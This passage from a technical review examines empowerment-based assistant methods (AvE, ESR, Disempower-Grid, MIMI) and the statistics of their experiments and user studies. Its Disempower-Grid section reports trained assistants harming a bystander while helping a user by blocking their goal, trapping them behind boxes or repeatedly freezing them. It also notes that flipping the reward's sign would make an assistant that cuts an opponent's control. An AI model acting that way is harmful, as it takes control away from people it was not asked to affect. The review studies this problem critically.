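AvE earned about the same reward as the random assistant in Coordination Ring, but 62 percent as much in Asymmetric Advantages and 7 percent as much in Cramped Room. The paper's description of AvE as "no better than a random controller" therefore understates how badly it did.

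The random assistant is also a more informative comparison for ESR than AvE is. In Cramped Room, ESR scores 18 times as high as AvE but only 32 percent higher than the random assistant. Its lead over the random assistant is 21 percent in Asymmetric Advantages and 40 percent in Coordination Ring. If the ± figures are standard errors, as in the paper's plots, the lead in Cramped Room is more than five times ESR's error, which is convincing. In Asymmetric Advantages, the lead is only 2.4 times ESR's error, and the table gives no error for the random assistant. The Coordination Ring figures come from only five training runs, compared with 15 for Cramped Room.

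In Coordination Ring, the ESR assistant tended to wait for the cook to put an onion in an empty pot, then add one itself, although another pot was nearly full. Filling that pot might have produced a dish sooner, but following the cook made the cook's choice of pot matter more, which is what the assistant was trained to do. The assistant also earned a higher reward than the other methods, but a partner told to make as many dishes as possible might well have acted differently.

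### Why AvE may have failed in the kitchen

The researchers attribute this result to random simulated play, which they say does not scale to complex environments. A cook has six possible actions, so the chance of a particular sequence of eight occurring at random is about one in 1.7 million. Fetching an ingredient and delivering it somewhere useful can easily take eight actions. Random simulations therefore show the cook wandering about and almost never preparing food, so the bonus mostly measures how far the cook could wander.

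ESR avoids this because it learns from a cook who is cooking. An onion placed within reach changes what the cook does next, so it can affect effective empowerment even if a random walker would ignore it.

Poor estimates still don't fully explain a score of 5 when random movement earns 69. Reward inference also did worse than random in Cramped Room, which suggests that any assistant standing in the wrong place lowers the score in this layout. A random assistant soon moves out of the way, but one that has found a position with a high bonus may stay there, which could stop the cook from working in such a narrow kitchen. This is a guess, which recordings of the AvE assistant in Cramped Room would confirm or rule out.

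### The baseline and the simulated cook

The team that reported AvE's poor results was promoting a competing method. Researchers usually tune their own method more carefully than the ones they compare it with, and Du and colleagues had found that AvE depends on a suitable weight and a well-chosen estimate. Anca Dragan worked on both AvE and ESR, so the team had some inside knowledge of the older method. But the ESR paper describes earlier empowerment-based assistants, apparently including AvE, as looking only one time step ahead, while Du and colleagues' version simulates whole sequences of actions. If the baseline looked only one step ahead, it was weaker than the original. The ESR team released their code, so other researchers can check this.

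The retests also leave out the kind of task reward that the lander copilot had. An assistant that learns from empowerment alone has no other signal to correct a bad empowerment estimate, so AvE's failure in the kitchen does not show that the empowerment bonus would fail alongside a task reward.

All the people in these experiments were simulated, which the researchers list as a limitation. The imitation cook is more lifelike than the greedy walker on the grid because it copies what people did in recorded games. But it has no examples to follow when an assistant does something those people's partners never did, such as blocking a passage for a whole game. A real cook would probably try another route or complain, so the results may exaggerate how much harm a badly placed assistant does. They may also leave out the benefit of a person getting used to a helpful assistant.

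In both settings, the assistant acts on the surroundings and does not change the person's commands. ESR's reward should discourage a copilot from overriding a pilot, but neither experiment tests this with shared controls.

### A second person on the grid

The ESR team ask whom an assistant should empower, and note that a designer could reverse the sign of the reward to make an "assistant" that reduces a political opponent's control. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* examines an unintended version of the problem, in which helping one person takes control away from someone else.

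The study's test suite, Disempower-Grid, puts a user, a bystander and an assistant on a five-by-five grid with boxes and walls. The user and the bystander each follow a program that plans a path to their own goal, and each earns a point for reaching it. The goal then reappears somewhere else. The assistant trains for 1.25 million steps and gets a reward only for helping the user.

To measure the effect on the bystander, the software estimates the bystander's empowerment at every step of a 50-step game and adds up the estimates, weighting later steps slightly less. It does this with the trained assistant and again with an assistant that acts at random. Bystander disempowerment is the total with the random assistant minus the total with the trained one, so a positive figure means the bystander had less control with the trained assistant.

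The researchers generated 400 layouts, 100 for each of four sets of abilities. On each layout, they trained one assistant to maximise the user's empowerment and another to help the user reach a goal. The table shows how often the bystander lost empowerment.

| What the assistant can do | Trained on empowerment | Trained on the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to its body | 43% | 49% |
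| Push or pull boxes next to its body | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box, without having a body | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The study calls the goal-based method "goal inference", but according to its appendix, that assistant's observations include the user's goal. Wrong guesses about the user therefore do not explain why it harmed bystanders more often.

The two methods differed significantly only when the assistant had no body, and the gap widened to 69 percentage points when it could freeze the bystander. Under empowerment, the rate fell significantly from 56 to 31 percent when the assistant could move any box, so greater ability did not by itself mean more harm. The further drop to 27 percent could be chance. The researchers suggest that an assistant with more ways to help the user is less likely to need one that hurts the bystander.

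### Blocking, neglect and freezing

The researchers watched games from the layouts with the most disempowerment to see what was going wrong. In one game, an assistant that could only push boxes pushed them towards the bystander's goal. Unable to pull them back, it then stood on the goal for the rest of the game while the bystander kept trying to get in. This happened under empowerment but not under goal inference, probably because an assistant clearing a path to the user's goal has less reason to stop somewhere else.

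An assistant that could also pull boxes moved them away from the sides of the grid, built a narrow passage and stood in it until the user came that way. Training runs on the same layout varied a lot, so this passage did not appear every time.

An assistant with no body sometimes harmed the bystander by neglect. In one layout, the bystander started in a corner behind a box that the assistant never moved. The user's goal never appeared in that corner, so freeing the bystander earned the user no points. The harm was greater under goal inference than under empowerment, which gives the assistant some reason to open up the corner because the user might then be able to go there.

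The most direct method is freezing, which stops the bystander from moving for three steps. The goal-inference assistant did this repeatedly when the bystander tried to move near the user. The researchers hypothesize that it treats the bystander's movements as noise that interferes with the user's goal. The empowerment assistant calculates its reward as if the bystander moves at random, and they think this removes the reason to freeze anyone.

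That last step doesn't always hold, because someone moving at random near the user can still step into the user's path. This makes the outcome of the user's actions less certain and lowers the user's empowerment. An assistant maximising empowerment should therefore sometimes gain by freezing a nearby bystander. The results suggest that this gain was usually too small to matter on these grids, but it might matter in a crowded corridor or with a longer freeze.

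The study also proves a theorem about when a bystander loses out overall. Suppose a trained assistant chooses ten more harmful actions than a random one would, and each lowers the bystander's total empowerment by at least 0.2 units. If everything else the assistant does raises it by at most 1.5 units, the bystander ends up at least 0.5 units worse off. The arithmetic is sound, but applying it requires knowing how the assistant behaves, so a designer cannot use the theorem to predict which rooms will leave a bystander worse off.

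### Counting the losses

These percentages are relative to a random assistant, which differs from no assistant because it keeps moving boxes and sometimes frees a trapped bystander by luck. The neglected bystander in the corner therefore counts as disempowered, even though they would have been just as stuck without an assistant. In the freezing condition, the random assistant presumably also freezes the bystander now and then, which lowers the baseline and makes a trained assistant that rarely freezes anyone look better.

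The percentages also don't measure the size of each loss. The study counts any fall as disempowerment, however small. Unless the researchers applied a stricter test, an assistant with no real effect on the bystander would still show a fall in about half of all layouts, because random differences between games go in either direction, so rates of 43 or 56 percent are hard to interpret. The difference between 27 and 96 percent on the same layouts is far too large to be chance.

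The study's measure is named effective empowerment, but the algorithm in its appendix calculates something narrower. It tries each next move for the bystander, has everyone move at random for two more steps, and measures how much information the first move carries about the bystander's final position. On open floor, with four directions and the option to stay put, this comes to about 0.71 bits. Empowerment as defined at the start, with three freely chosen moves, would be log2 25, or 4.64 bits.

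This calculation assumes that everyone moves at random, so the trained assistant's behavior affects the result only through the positions it leads to. An assistant that always steps into a doorway when the bystander approaches gets the same score as a harmless one until it has taken that step. The same calculation produces the user's empowerment, which is the training reward. The results therefore apply to this estimate of empowerment, and AvE's variance bonus or ESR might produce different rates.

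The layouts also make conflict likely. The generator starts the user in a spot that boxes can close off and puts boxes around it, then places the remaining boxes away from the bystander's shortest route to the goal. The user therefore starts with much to gain and the bystander with much to lose. The percentages show that harm to bystanders can arise in many different arrangements, but it may be less common in an ordinary room.

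### Pedestrians around a robot

Bystanders can also lose control near a robot that has no user to assist. *In Search of a Lost Metric* (Baddam, Chalaki and colleagues, 2025) measured the empowerment of simulated pedestrians while a robot crossed their path. Everyone started on a circle and headed for the opposite side. The researchers ran 500 trials with each of four robot steering methods, none of which was designed to raise empowerment.

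Pedestrians' empowerment fell as they converged on the centre and recovered afterwards, and it was lower in denser crowds. Much of this is due to the pedestrians getting in each other's way, so it is stronger evidence that the measure works than that the robots reduced pedestrians' empowerment. However, Baddam and colleagues report significant differences between the steering methods. They argue that empowerment is more informative than a standard measure of discomfort, which stays at zero until someone gets too close.

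Judging a robot by its average empowerment also requires its collision rate, because a collision ends the trial and the average covers only the time before it. A robot that drives into people can therefore score well. The researchers acknowledge that methods with low success rates can still show higher empowerment. In their simulations, the robot that drove in a straight line completed only 5 percent of its trials, compared with 99 percent for the best of the four.

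An earlier study, *Social Navigation with Human Empowerment driven Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), used pedestrians' empowerment as a reward to train a robot to disturb people as little as possible. A personal assistant has a harder problem, because it has to weigh bystanders' control against its user's.

### Empowering everyone at once

The obvious remedy is to reward the assistant for the user's empowerment plus the bystander's. The Disempower-Grid researchers tested this on 110 more layouts, in which people had to pick up a key before entering their goal. An assistant that empowered only the user disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. With the joint reward, the bystander's empowerment rose in 52 percent of those 106 and did not change significantly in the rest.

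Bystanders also reached their goals more often, but users did so significantly less often. In one layout the researchers illustrate, both people still did better than with a random assistant, so the user lost only part of the benefit. Whether that is a good trade depends on whose assistant it is and how large the user's loss is, but the researchers report only that the loss is statistically significant. A hospital might accept slower help for a nurse if patients can still get down the corridor, while someone who buys a powered wheelchair may object if it gives way to every passer-by.

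An equal sum has a further weakness, which is that it does not matter who gets the control. The sum goes up if the user gains four bits and the bystander loses their last one. Heitzig and Potham propose a way of adding up people's power that prevents this:

P = −log2 of the sum of 2^(−ξ × power) over all people

The number ξ, which must be above zero, sets how strongly the formula protects people with little power. The table compares three invented outcomes with ξ = 1.

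| Outcome | User | Bystander | Equal sum | Heitzig and Potham's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant does nothing | 1 bit | 1 bit | 2 | 0 |
| It shuts the bystander in | 5 bits | 0 bits | 5 | −0.04 |
| It clears some space for both | 2 bits | 2 bits | 4 | 1 |

Shutting the bystander in scores higher than doing nothing under the equal sum, but lower under the other formula. With ξ = 1, if the user and the bystander each start with one bit, no gain for the user could make up for the bystander losing that bit. With ξ = 2, no gain for three other people could make up for it. Heitzig and Potham admit that this may look extreme, but defend it on the grounds that everyone has certain minimal rights.

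A personal assistant using this formula would give its own user no priority, because the formula treats everyone alike. It would also need to know what each person nearby can do, as it would with the joint reward, and it would need a list of goals and a model of behaviour for each of them. It can learn some of this about a user it works with every day, but it may see a passer-by for only a few seconds.

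## The user study with twenty players

The pilots, cooks and bystanders in the experiments so far were all programs. Du and colleagues also had twenty people play Lunar Lander with two copilots, the first trained with the variance bonus and the second without it. The players landed almost twice as often with the first, a gain far too large to be chance. But the study compared only these two copilots, so we can't tell whether the bonus gave players more control or just steadied the craft.

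### How the study worked

Du and colleagues recruited 11 men and 9 women aged 21 to 49, with an average age of 25. Each player learned the rules, played 25 practice games, and then played 50 games with each copilot. Games lasted 20 seconds or less, so each player flew for at most 42 minutes. The researchers counterbalanced the order of the two copilots, so that improvement with practice would not favour either, and did not tell the players how the copilots differed.

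Both copilots had played 500 games with the simulated Laggy pilot before the study, and both kept learning while people played. The empowerment weight was again 0.001. Because every player flew with both copilots, differences in skill between players could not have caused the gap.

Counterbalancing does not remove every effect of order, because people may carry habits from one copilot to the next. In *Operation and Imitation under Safety-Aware Shared Control*, Broad, Murphey and Argall (2019) had 20 people fly a similar lander with and without a stabilising copilot. Those who flew with the copilot first later succeeded in 46 percent of their unaided trials, compared with 34 percent for those who began unaided, though this difference could be chance (p = 0.06). If people also learned from good assistance in the 2020 study, those who began with the better copilot would have done better with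 the worse one afterwards, and the true gap between the copilots would be somewhat larger than the measured one.

Bad assistance may also have lasting effects. A reviewer of the paper by Du and colleagues watched the video of copilots taking over and crashing, and wondered how this had affected people's later play. The reviewer added that an overly aggressive copilot could change how a person behaves.

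### Landings out of fifty

| | Without the bonus | With the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Average landing rate | 17% | 33% |
| Average landings out of 50 | 8.5 | 16.5 |
| Standard deviation between players, in landings | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| Standard deviation expected from chance alone, in landings | 2.7 | 3.3 |

Players made an average of eight more landings each with the bonus. A paired t-test, which compares each player's two results, gave p < 0.0001. If the bonus made no difference, a gap this large would appear in fewer than one study in 10,000.

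Du and colleagues give no margin of error for the 16-point gain, but the p-value shows how large it could be. With 20 players, a p-value below 0.0001 means the average gain is at least 4.9 times its standard error. The standard error is therefore at most 3.3 points, and the 95 percent confidence interval is no wider than about 9 to 23 points, or 5 to 11 landings. If the individual gains roughly followed a bell curve, at least 17 of the 20 players landed more often with the bonus.

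The last row of the table shows how much results would vary if all players had the same underlying landing rate. A player who lands 17 percent of the time averages 8.5 landings in 50 games, with a standard deviation from luck alone of √(50 × 0.17 × 0.83), or 2.7 landings. The observed standard deviation without the bonus was 4.5, so some players really did better than others. With the bonus, it was 3.5, close to the 3.3 expected from luck.

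This could mean the bonus helped weaker players most. It could also mean the copilot did so much of the flying that the player's skill hardly mattered, which would conflict with the method's aim of increasing human control. The player must have mattered to some extent, because the copilot couldn't see the flags. In the simulations, the best copilot with the bonus landed only about 10 percent of the time with a pilot that pressed nothing. Individual results would help to separate the two explanations. But with only 20 players, a standard deviation is a rough estimate, and real differences in skill may have been as large with the bonus as without it.

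The p-value may not account for variation between training runs. Du and colleagues do not say whether they trained a new pair of copilots for each player. If they did, the p-value accounts for it. If all twenty players started with copies of the same two copilots, the study shows that one particular copilot was better than another, and a second training run might have produced a larger or smaller gap.

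Even with the bonus, players failed in two-thirds of their games. As with the simulated pilots, Du and colleagues don't report how many of these failures were crashes and how many were time-outs.

### What the players thought

After playing, participants rated their agreement with seven statements about each copilot, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The table shortens the statements slightly.

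| Statement | Without the bonus | With the bonus | p | Corrected p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I had enough control over the lander | 3.6 | 4.7 | 0.025 | 0.175 |
| It often overrode useful commands | 5.35 | 4.5 | 0.053 | 0.371 |
| It did not help enough | 3.45 | 3 | 0.14 | 0.98 |
| It helped too much | 3.95 | 3.15 | 0.12 | 0.84 |
| It got better over time | 5.75 | 6.25 | 0.096 | 0.672 |
| It made parts of the task easier | 5.55 | 6.4 | 0.001 | 0.007 |
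| It improved my performance | 5.6 | 6.4 | 0.032 | 0.21 |

The more statements a survey tests, the more likely one of them is to show a difference by luck. The Bonferroni correction allows for this by multiplying each p-value by the number of tests, here seven. Only one difference remains significant at the usual threshold of 0.05, namely that the copilot with the bonus made parts of the task easier. Holm's method, which is less strict, gives the same result, because the second-smallest p-value is 0.025 and would need to be below 0.0083.

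The differences on control and overriding are therefore no longer significant after the correction. This matters because the method is supposed to increase control. Du and colleagues write in the NeurIPS abstract that their objective "increases the person's autonomy", but in another version they write that it "preserves" autonomy, which fits the survey better.

The survey doesn't show that control stayed the same, either. All seven averages favour the copilot with the bonus, and the gap is largest on control, at 1.1 points. If the researchers had named control as their main question in advance, they could have tested it without a correction and found a significant difference. But the agreement among the seven items is weaker support than it looks, since a player who likes one copilot will probably rate it well on everything.

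The midpoint of the scale is 4, so an average of 4.5 means players leaned towards agreeing that even the better copilot often overrode useful commands. Their average rating for having enough control was 4.7, only slightly above neutral. They were much more positive about the help they received, which suggests that a copilot can make a game easier without making people feel in charge of it.

The statement about control also covers both how in control players feel and how far they believe their inputs affect the craft's path, and these may differ. Someone flying alone decides every command but may not feel in control if the craft keeps tumbling. For this reason, *Shared Autonomy with IDA* (2024), a later Lunar Lander study with eight people, used a separate question for each. A copilot that steadies the craft and blocks sideways commands might raise the first rating and lower the second, which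 the 2020 survey couldn't detect.

Participants also compared the two copilots directly by responding to two statements, that they preferred the copilot with the bonus and that they were more successful with it. Du and colleagues combined the answers because they were so similar (a Cronbach's alpha of 0.96, where 1 is perfect consistency). The average was 4.9, with a standard deviation of 2, and the most common answer was 7.

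An average of 4.9 with 7 as the most common answer means a fair number of people were neutral or preferred the other copilot. Du and colleagues report no test of the average, but for 20 people its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 4.0 to 5.8, so the overall preference is borderline. This is surprising because at least 17 of them probably landed more often with the bonus. Perhaps people remembered a few dramatic games better than their totals, or preferred flying with one copilot even though they did better with the other. The near-identical answers to the two statements make the second explanation less likely.

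### Steadier flight, less sideways control

The players' comments help explain the mixed ratings. According to Du and colleagues, the comments suggest that the copilot with the bonus generally kept the craft steadier but left players less control over the left and right thrusters. Most players managed to steer towards the flags while the copilot slowed the craft and kept it level. The copilot without the bonus steadied the craft only some of the time, and sometimes took over and flew away from the goal.

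Recorded flights show the same pattern. In one game without the bonus, the copilot swings the craft left while the player is trying to go right. In another, it brakes too little, and the craft comes down too fast to land on its legs. With the bonus, the craft moves more slowly, and in one game the copilot straightens it after the player approaches the flags from an awkward angle. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues describe this on their project page as slowing the lander down "to increase human control". These are selected examples, and the researchers don't report average speeds or tilts for all 2,000 games, although the game could easily have recorded them.

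In Lunar Lander, a player may well benefit from losing some sideways thrust in exchange for several more seconds to use the rest. Whether this gives the player more control depends on the time span considered. The player can do less over the next half-second, because the copilot rejects some commands, but can reach more landing sites over the whole game, because the craft is less likely to crash on the way. The bonus measures neither effect, because it leaves out the copilot's interventions.

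### Did the copilots learn from the players?

Du and colleagues write that their fast bonus allowed the copilot "to learn alongside each human player in real time". The reviewer who asked about people's later play doubted this, and asked whether the copilots learned anything in only 50 games with a person if they had already trained for 500 games with a simulated pilot. The reviewer proposed comparing the copilots before and after those 50 games, and later noted that the researchers' reply had not addressed these concerns.

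The published paper by Du and colleagues gives the number of practice games with the Laggy pilot but not the comparison. Du's thesis reprints the study with the same results and doesn't add the comparison either.

Players agreed strongly that both copilots got better over time, with ratings of 5.75 and 6.25, but the survey can't establish that the copilots did. The players were improving too, and they would find it hard to tell whether a copilot had learned to follow them or they had learned to lead it. Comparing landing rates in the first and last 25 games would have the same problem. To separate the players' learning from the copilot's, some players would have to fly with a frozen copy of the copilot that cannot learn. If they improved as much as the others, the improvement came from the players.

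Even if the copilots learned nothing from people, the main result would hold, because the study would still be a fair comparison of two fixed copilots. The case for the variance bonus would be weaker, though, because its speed matters only if the copilot learns during play. If the copilots learned only from practice with a simulated pilot, the researchers could have used a slower, more accurate estimate of empowerment without making anyone wait.

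It is also odd that the bonus helped people so much after this kind of practice, because it had made no real difference for the Laggy pilot in the simulations. Either the copilots did learn something from people, or steady flying helps a person in ways that it does not help a program that is only slow to change its actions. A test with frozen copilots could also help distinguish these explanations.

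### Comparisons the study left out

The design isolates the effect of the bonus well, apart from the uncertainty about training runs. But the size and meaning of that effect also depend on other comparisons, and Du and colleagues report no results for people flying alone, with a goal-inferring copilot, or with a copilot designed only to steady the craft.

Without results for unaided players, we can't tell how much either copilot helped. The copilot without the bonus may have made people play worse, as it did with the simulated Noisy pilot. If so, part of the 16-point gain came from undoing that harm. Players rated this copilot 5.6 out of 7 for improving their performance, which suggests that it helped, but the rating is only their impression. If people flew their 25 practice games alone, those games could give a rough estimate of unaided performance, though probably a low one because the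 players were still learning.

The study that Du's team built on did include this comparison. Reddy and colleagues had 12 people play 30 games alone and 30 with a copilot, and also had the copilot play alone. Every participant landed significantly more often and crashed significantly less often with the copilot than alone. The teams also landed more often than the copilot alone, but they crashed more often too. These results show that both partners contributed, which the 2020 study can't show directly.

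The study did not test a goal-inferring copilot, even though the case for AvE rests largely on the weaknesses of goal inference. The 2018 simulations suggest that such a copilot would have been a serious competitor. Reddy and colleagues gave one copilot the possible landing sites and a model of how a pilot flies towards each. With the Laggy pilot, it did better than a copilot that received only the pilot's raw commands. They concluded that designers should use this kind of inference whenever they have an approximately correct model of the user. Such a model is harder to get for a person than for a program, so the advantage might shrink or disappear with real players. The 2020 study shows that the bonus improves a goal-agnostic copilot, but not whether people do better with that copilot than with one that infers their goal.

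The study also tested only the substitute, not true empowerment. The reviewer who doubted the copilots' learning objected that the paper still treats the lander results as support for the empowerment method in general.

### More control, or just a steadier craft?

The study's most important omission is a comparison with a plain stabiliser, a copilot that damps speed and tilt without using empowerment. One would expect such a copilot to produce everything that players and researchers reported about the better copilot (slower flight, a more level craft and some loss of sideways control).

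Other experiments show that steadying a lander can help people a great deal. Broad and colleagues built a copilot that had no information about the task. It calculated commands that would reduce tilt, rotation and speed, so on its own it would have hovered. It passed on the person's command if that pushed in roughly the same direction as its own, and blocked it otherwise. The copilot took over near an obstacle.

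People completed 96.0 percent of their trials with this copilot and 38.5 percent without it. In the simplest of the three environments, their average successful flight lengthened from 15.5 to 27.0 seconds with the copilot, while the final speed fell from 23.6 to 7.9 metres per second and the final tilt from 45.5 to 2.7 degrees. This resembles what Du and colleagues describe, but the task was easier. Participants only had to fly across a line, at any speed and angle, whereas players in the 2020 study had to land between two flags.

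Schaff and Walter (2020), in *Residual Policy Learning for Shared Autonomy*, came closer to the same task. They trained a copilot to avoid crashes while changing the pilot's commands as little as possible. It had no empowerment term and was not given the goal, and people landed more often with it than without it. Reddy and colleagues' copilot had no empowerment term either, yet some users found that it stabilised the craft too aggressively, which slowed the descent.

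These results make damping a credible explanation, and the study can't rule it out. They don't prove that a plain stabiliser would have matched the bonus, because the copilots, controls and tasks all differed. The 2020 copilot without the bonus also shows that a landing reward alone does not guarantee steady flight.

The two explanations overlap to some extent. Zhao and colleagues point out that near an unstable balance point, such as a pendulum's upright position, moving towards higher empowerment is equivalent to stabilising the system. Du and colleagues likewise expected the bonus to help because a more stable lander is easier to control. On this view, empowerment works by making flight steadier, so steadier flight in the results supports the theory.

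This argument is weaker for the lander than for the pendulum. In open air, the craft's speed doesn't affect how far the simulated flights scatter. If the craft is already falling at two metres per second, all ten flights start with that speed, so their end points all shift by the same distance. A tilt mostly turns the pattern of end points without widening it. (Putting all coordinates into a single list complicates this, because the result then also depends on where the end points are.) For most of a flight, then, the bonus does little to directly favour a slow, level craft over a fast, tilted one.

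The bonus gives the copilot two indirect reasons to slow the craft down. Close to the ground, a fast craft will hit the surface in all ten simulated flights, while a slow one can still end up in many different places. The bonus also rewards the copilot for staying in the air longer, as in the earlier toy model. Only the first reason is related to control. A fixed reward for every step in the air would have the same effect as the second, without requiring any simulated flights.

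This suggests two simple baselines, one copilot that receives a fixed reward per step and another that receives larger penalties for speed and tilt. The researchers would have to tune the reward and the penalties as carefully as they tuned the empowerment weight. If players landed in about 33 percent of games with either copilot, the variance calculation would be unnecessary for this game. If they did clearly worse with both, the case for the empowerment bonus would be much stronger.

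A tie would still leave one argument for the bonus. Du and colleagues contrast it with older aids such as virtual fixtures, which are software barriers that guide or block movement, and potential fields, which push a machine away from obstacles. Designers have to work out these aids for each machine, while the bonus produced steady flight without anyone specifying it. That could be an advantage on a machine whose designers don't know what to damp. On a lander they do know, and the 2018 reward already penalised speed and tilt. Testing the advantage would require trying the same bonus on several unfamiliar machines.

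The extra comparison, between the bonus and a stabiliser, might need more players than the first. If results varied as much as in the 2020 study, and a player's results with two copilots were unrelated, 20 players would be enough to detect a difference of about 8 percentage points, but detecting a difference of 4 points would take about 65.

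## Learning a control interface from the user's own commands

The copilots described so far correct the actions of a pilot who already has working controls. A person who cannot hold a joystick might steer with eye movements or finger gestures instead, but then someone has to decide which gesture fires which thruster. In *First Contact*, Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2022) let software find this mapping by trial and error while the person uses the interface. Their method, the mutual information-maximizing interface (MIMI), needs no list of tasks, labelled examples or feedback from the user. The title refers to a thought experiment about taking commands from an extraterrestrial, whose idea of a natural interface nobody could guess.

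They designed their measure because they object to maximising influence alone, which they describe as AvE's aim. On a keyboard with scrambled keys, for example, each key still types a different character, so the typist has as much influence over the text as before. But typing is much harder, as flying is with the swapped lander keys described earlier.

### Adding a term for the user

The influence of a user's command x is I(x; s′ | s), the information it carries about the next state s′ given the current state s. Reddy and colleagues add a second quantity, I(s; x), the information the current state carries about the command.

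They assume that the more intuitive an interface is, the less noisy the user's commands are. Someone who understands the controls tends to give the same command in the same situation. Someone who doesn't may press keys at random when time is short, or try one after another to see what works. In the language of entropy, H(x | s) is low for the first person and high for the second. Low noise is not enough by itself, because a frustrated user who always gives the same command has no noise at all. The overall variety of commands, H(x), should therefore be high. The two quantities are

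I(s; x) = H(x) − H(x | s)

I(x; s′ | s) = H(x | s) − H(x | s, s′)

In the sum, H(x | s) cancels:

I(s; x) + I(x; s′ | s) = H(x) − H(x | s, s′) = I(x; (s, s′))

The objective is therefore the mutual information between a command and the accompanying change of state. But the term that cancels was supposed to penalise noisy commands. If every key types a different character, the character reveals the key, so H(x | s, s′) is zero and the score is H(x), the variety of keys pressed. Scrambling the keys does not lower the score. A confused typist who hits all the letters equally often would outscore a competent one, who uses some letters far more than others.

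A smaller example shows where the penalty appears. A light signals whether a person should move a cursor left or right, with each direction equally likely. Two keys move the cursor reliably. The person presses the wrong key 5 percent of the time when the keys are normal and 30 percent of the time when they are swapped. The figures are in bits.

| Keys | State and command | Command and next state | Sum | Score using the final state |
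|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.71 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Swapped | 0.12 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.12 |

Every bit that confusion removes from the first term reappears in the second, because a wrong press moves the cursor just as reliably as a right one. The last column uses the state at the end of the game instead of the next state, on the assumption that the person always corrects mistakes in time. A wrong press then doesn't affect the outcome, and the normal keys score better. The assumption about noise can therefore work, depending on how far ahead the software looks.

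The cancellation also has an advantage. The software has no information about the user's goal, so if someone gives different commands in the same situation, it can't distinguish confusion from a change of goal. A score that penalised all such variation would also penalise people for having several goals.

### Estimating the score and searching for a mapping

MIMI calculates the score from a record of states and commands, so unlike the variance bonus it needs no simulator. A neural network T learns to tell genuine records from altered ones, in which a command drawn at random from the data replaces the real one. In simplified form, the estimate is

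average of T over genuine records − average of e^T over altered records + 1

This estimate never exceeds the true mutual information, apart from sampling error, and training pushes it upward. If a person uses two reliable keys equally often, the best network gives each genuine record a value T of ln 2. Half of the altered records contain the right key, so e^T is 2 for those and 0 for the rest, which averages to 1. The estimate is then ln 2 − 1 + 1 = 0.69 nats, or one bit, which is the correct value. The full version has a second network that makes the estimate tighter.

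Reddy and colleagues calculate the final estimate on records held back from training, because a network can fit chance patterns in a small data set. They also stop training after 1,000 updates so that the user does not have to wait. The estimate has usually not settled by then, but they only need it to rank mappings.

The search uses Bayesian optimisation. The person plays ten games with one mapping, and the software computes that mapping's score. A statistical model then uses the scores so far to predict the scores of untried mappings, and the software picks a promising one for the next ten games. The mappings in the experiments are linear functions with one or eight adjustable numbers.

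### Does the score track success in old data?

In the first test, which involved no tuning, Reddy and colleagues took recordings from four earlier studies and compared each interface's score with how well people did on the task. The recordings contain more than 540,000 time steps from five domains. In one, people typed by looking at buttons. In two others, they used their gaze to make a simulated robot arm flip a light switch or reach for a bottle, with the system from *ASHA* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2022). The last two were sets of Lunar Lander games played on a keyboard, one of them from the 2018 copilot study.

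The average rank correlation between score and task reward was 0.43, and the score was predictive in four of the five domains. If both quantities followed bell curves, a correlation this size would mean that the higher of two scores goes with the higher reward about 65 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

This result is less certain than the 540,000 examples might suggest, because each point in the correlation is one person using one interface. The typing data have 36 points, from 12 people under three conditions, and the correlation is 0.45. Even if those points were independent, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 0.14 to 0.68. Skill may also explain part of the pattern, since a skilled person may give clearer commands and do better with any interface.

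Averaging over people removes most of that problem. In each domain, the interface with the highest average score also had the highest average reward. But there were few interfaces to rank. Typing had three conditions, and if the other four domains had two each, score and reward would agree on the best interface in all five by chance about 2 percent of the time.

That calculation doesn't account for a change Reddy and colleagues made during the study. In the data from the 2018 copilot, they first found a strong negative correlation between scores and results. The copilot prevented crashes by ignoring many of the pilot's commands, so commands carried less information about the next state. But a craft that stays in the air can still go where the pilot sends it, and when they compared commands with the state at the end of the game instead, the correlation became positive. They also used the final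 state for the bottle task. Without those two domains, the chance of picking every winner by luck is about 8 percent.

The reversal is still one of the study's more useful findings because it suggests that a copilot can reduce people's control over the next moment while increasing their control over the game. The AvE user study could not establish this. Du and colleagues could run the same calculation on the games their twenty players flew.

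MIMI still needs some knowledge of the task. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that someone has to know whether commands are meant to affect the next step or the end of the episode, and they call this the main limit on the method's generality. Choosing which state variables to use can also depend on knowing the task. For both sets of keyboard lander games, they used only the craft's horizontal position, which makes sense if you know that the landing site varies from left to right.

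### Twelve people and a rotated mouse

A score that correlates with success in old data may still be a poor target for optimisation, so Reddy and colleagues had 12 people use MIMI live. Participants steered a cursor from the centre of the screen to a random target. The position of the mouse set the cursor's velocity, but the software first rotated the direction by a fixed angle, which was the only thing MIMI could change.

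Each person played 50 games with random rotations, ten at each of five angles, and up to 300 games with MIMI. With an unfamiliar rotation, people set off in the wrong direction, wavered around the target or got stuck at the edge of the screen. As MIMI tuned the angle, they began to move in nearly straight lines. Their average distance from the target over a game became much smaller than with random rotations and approached that of a program that always heads straight for the target. The paper plots this gain but doesn't give a number for it. Across people and angles, the rank correlation between score and performance was 0.87, about twice the average in the old data.

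The random rotations are a weak baseline. Beating them shows that MIMI found an interface better than a random one, but an ordinary mouse with no rotation would have been a harder test. Practice may also account for some of the gain. The researchers varied which condition came first, but people played up to six times as many games with MIMI, so its last games always followed a lot of practice. Half of the participants had almost no practice when they started the random rotations. A fairer control would keep drawing random angles for 300 games.

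For most people, the search ended near a rotation of either 0 or 180 degrees. At 180 degrees, the cursor moves in the opposite direction to the mouse, but several participants found this easy to handle. One said that 90-degree rotations were the hardest. MIMI therefore finds mappings that people can learn, which may not be the ones they would expect.

*LIMIT* (Christie and Losey, 2023) describes the same ambiguity in signals sent from a machine to a person. If coloured lights are meant to guide someone to a lost phone, the person may read them backwards and walk away from it every time, yet the information measure would be no lower. Only the person can fix this, by noticing the failure and reading the lights the other way.

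The participants' ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, were less clear than their performance:

| Statement | Random rotations | MIMI | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| I felt in control | 4.08 | 4.92 | above 0.05 |
| The system responded as I expected | 4.17 | 4.75 | above 0.05 |
| The system improved over time | 3.33 | 5.83 | below 0.01 |
| I improved over time | 5.58 | 6.08 | above 0.05 |

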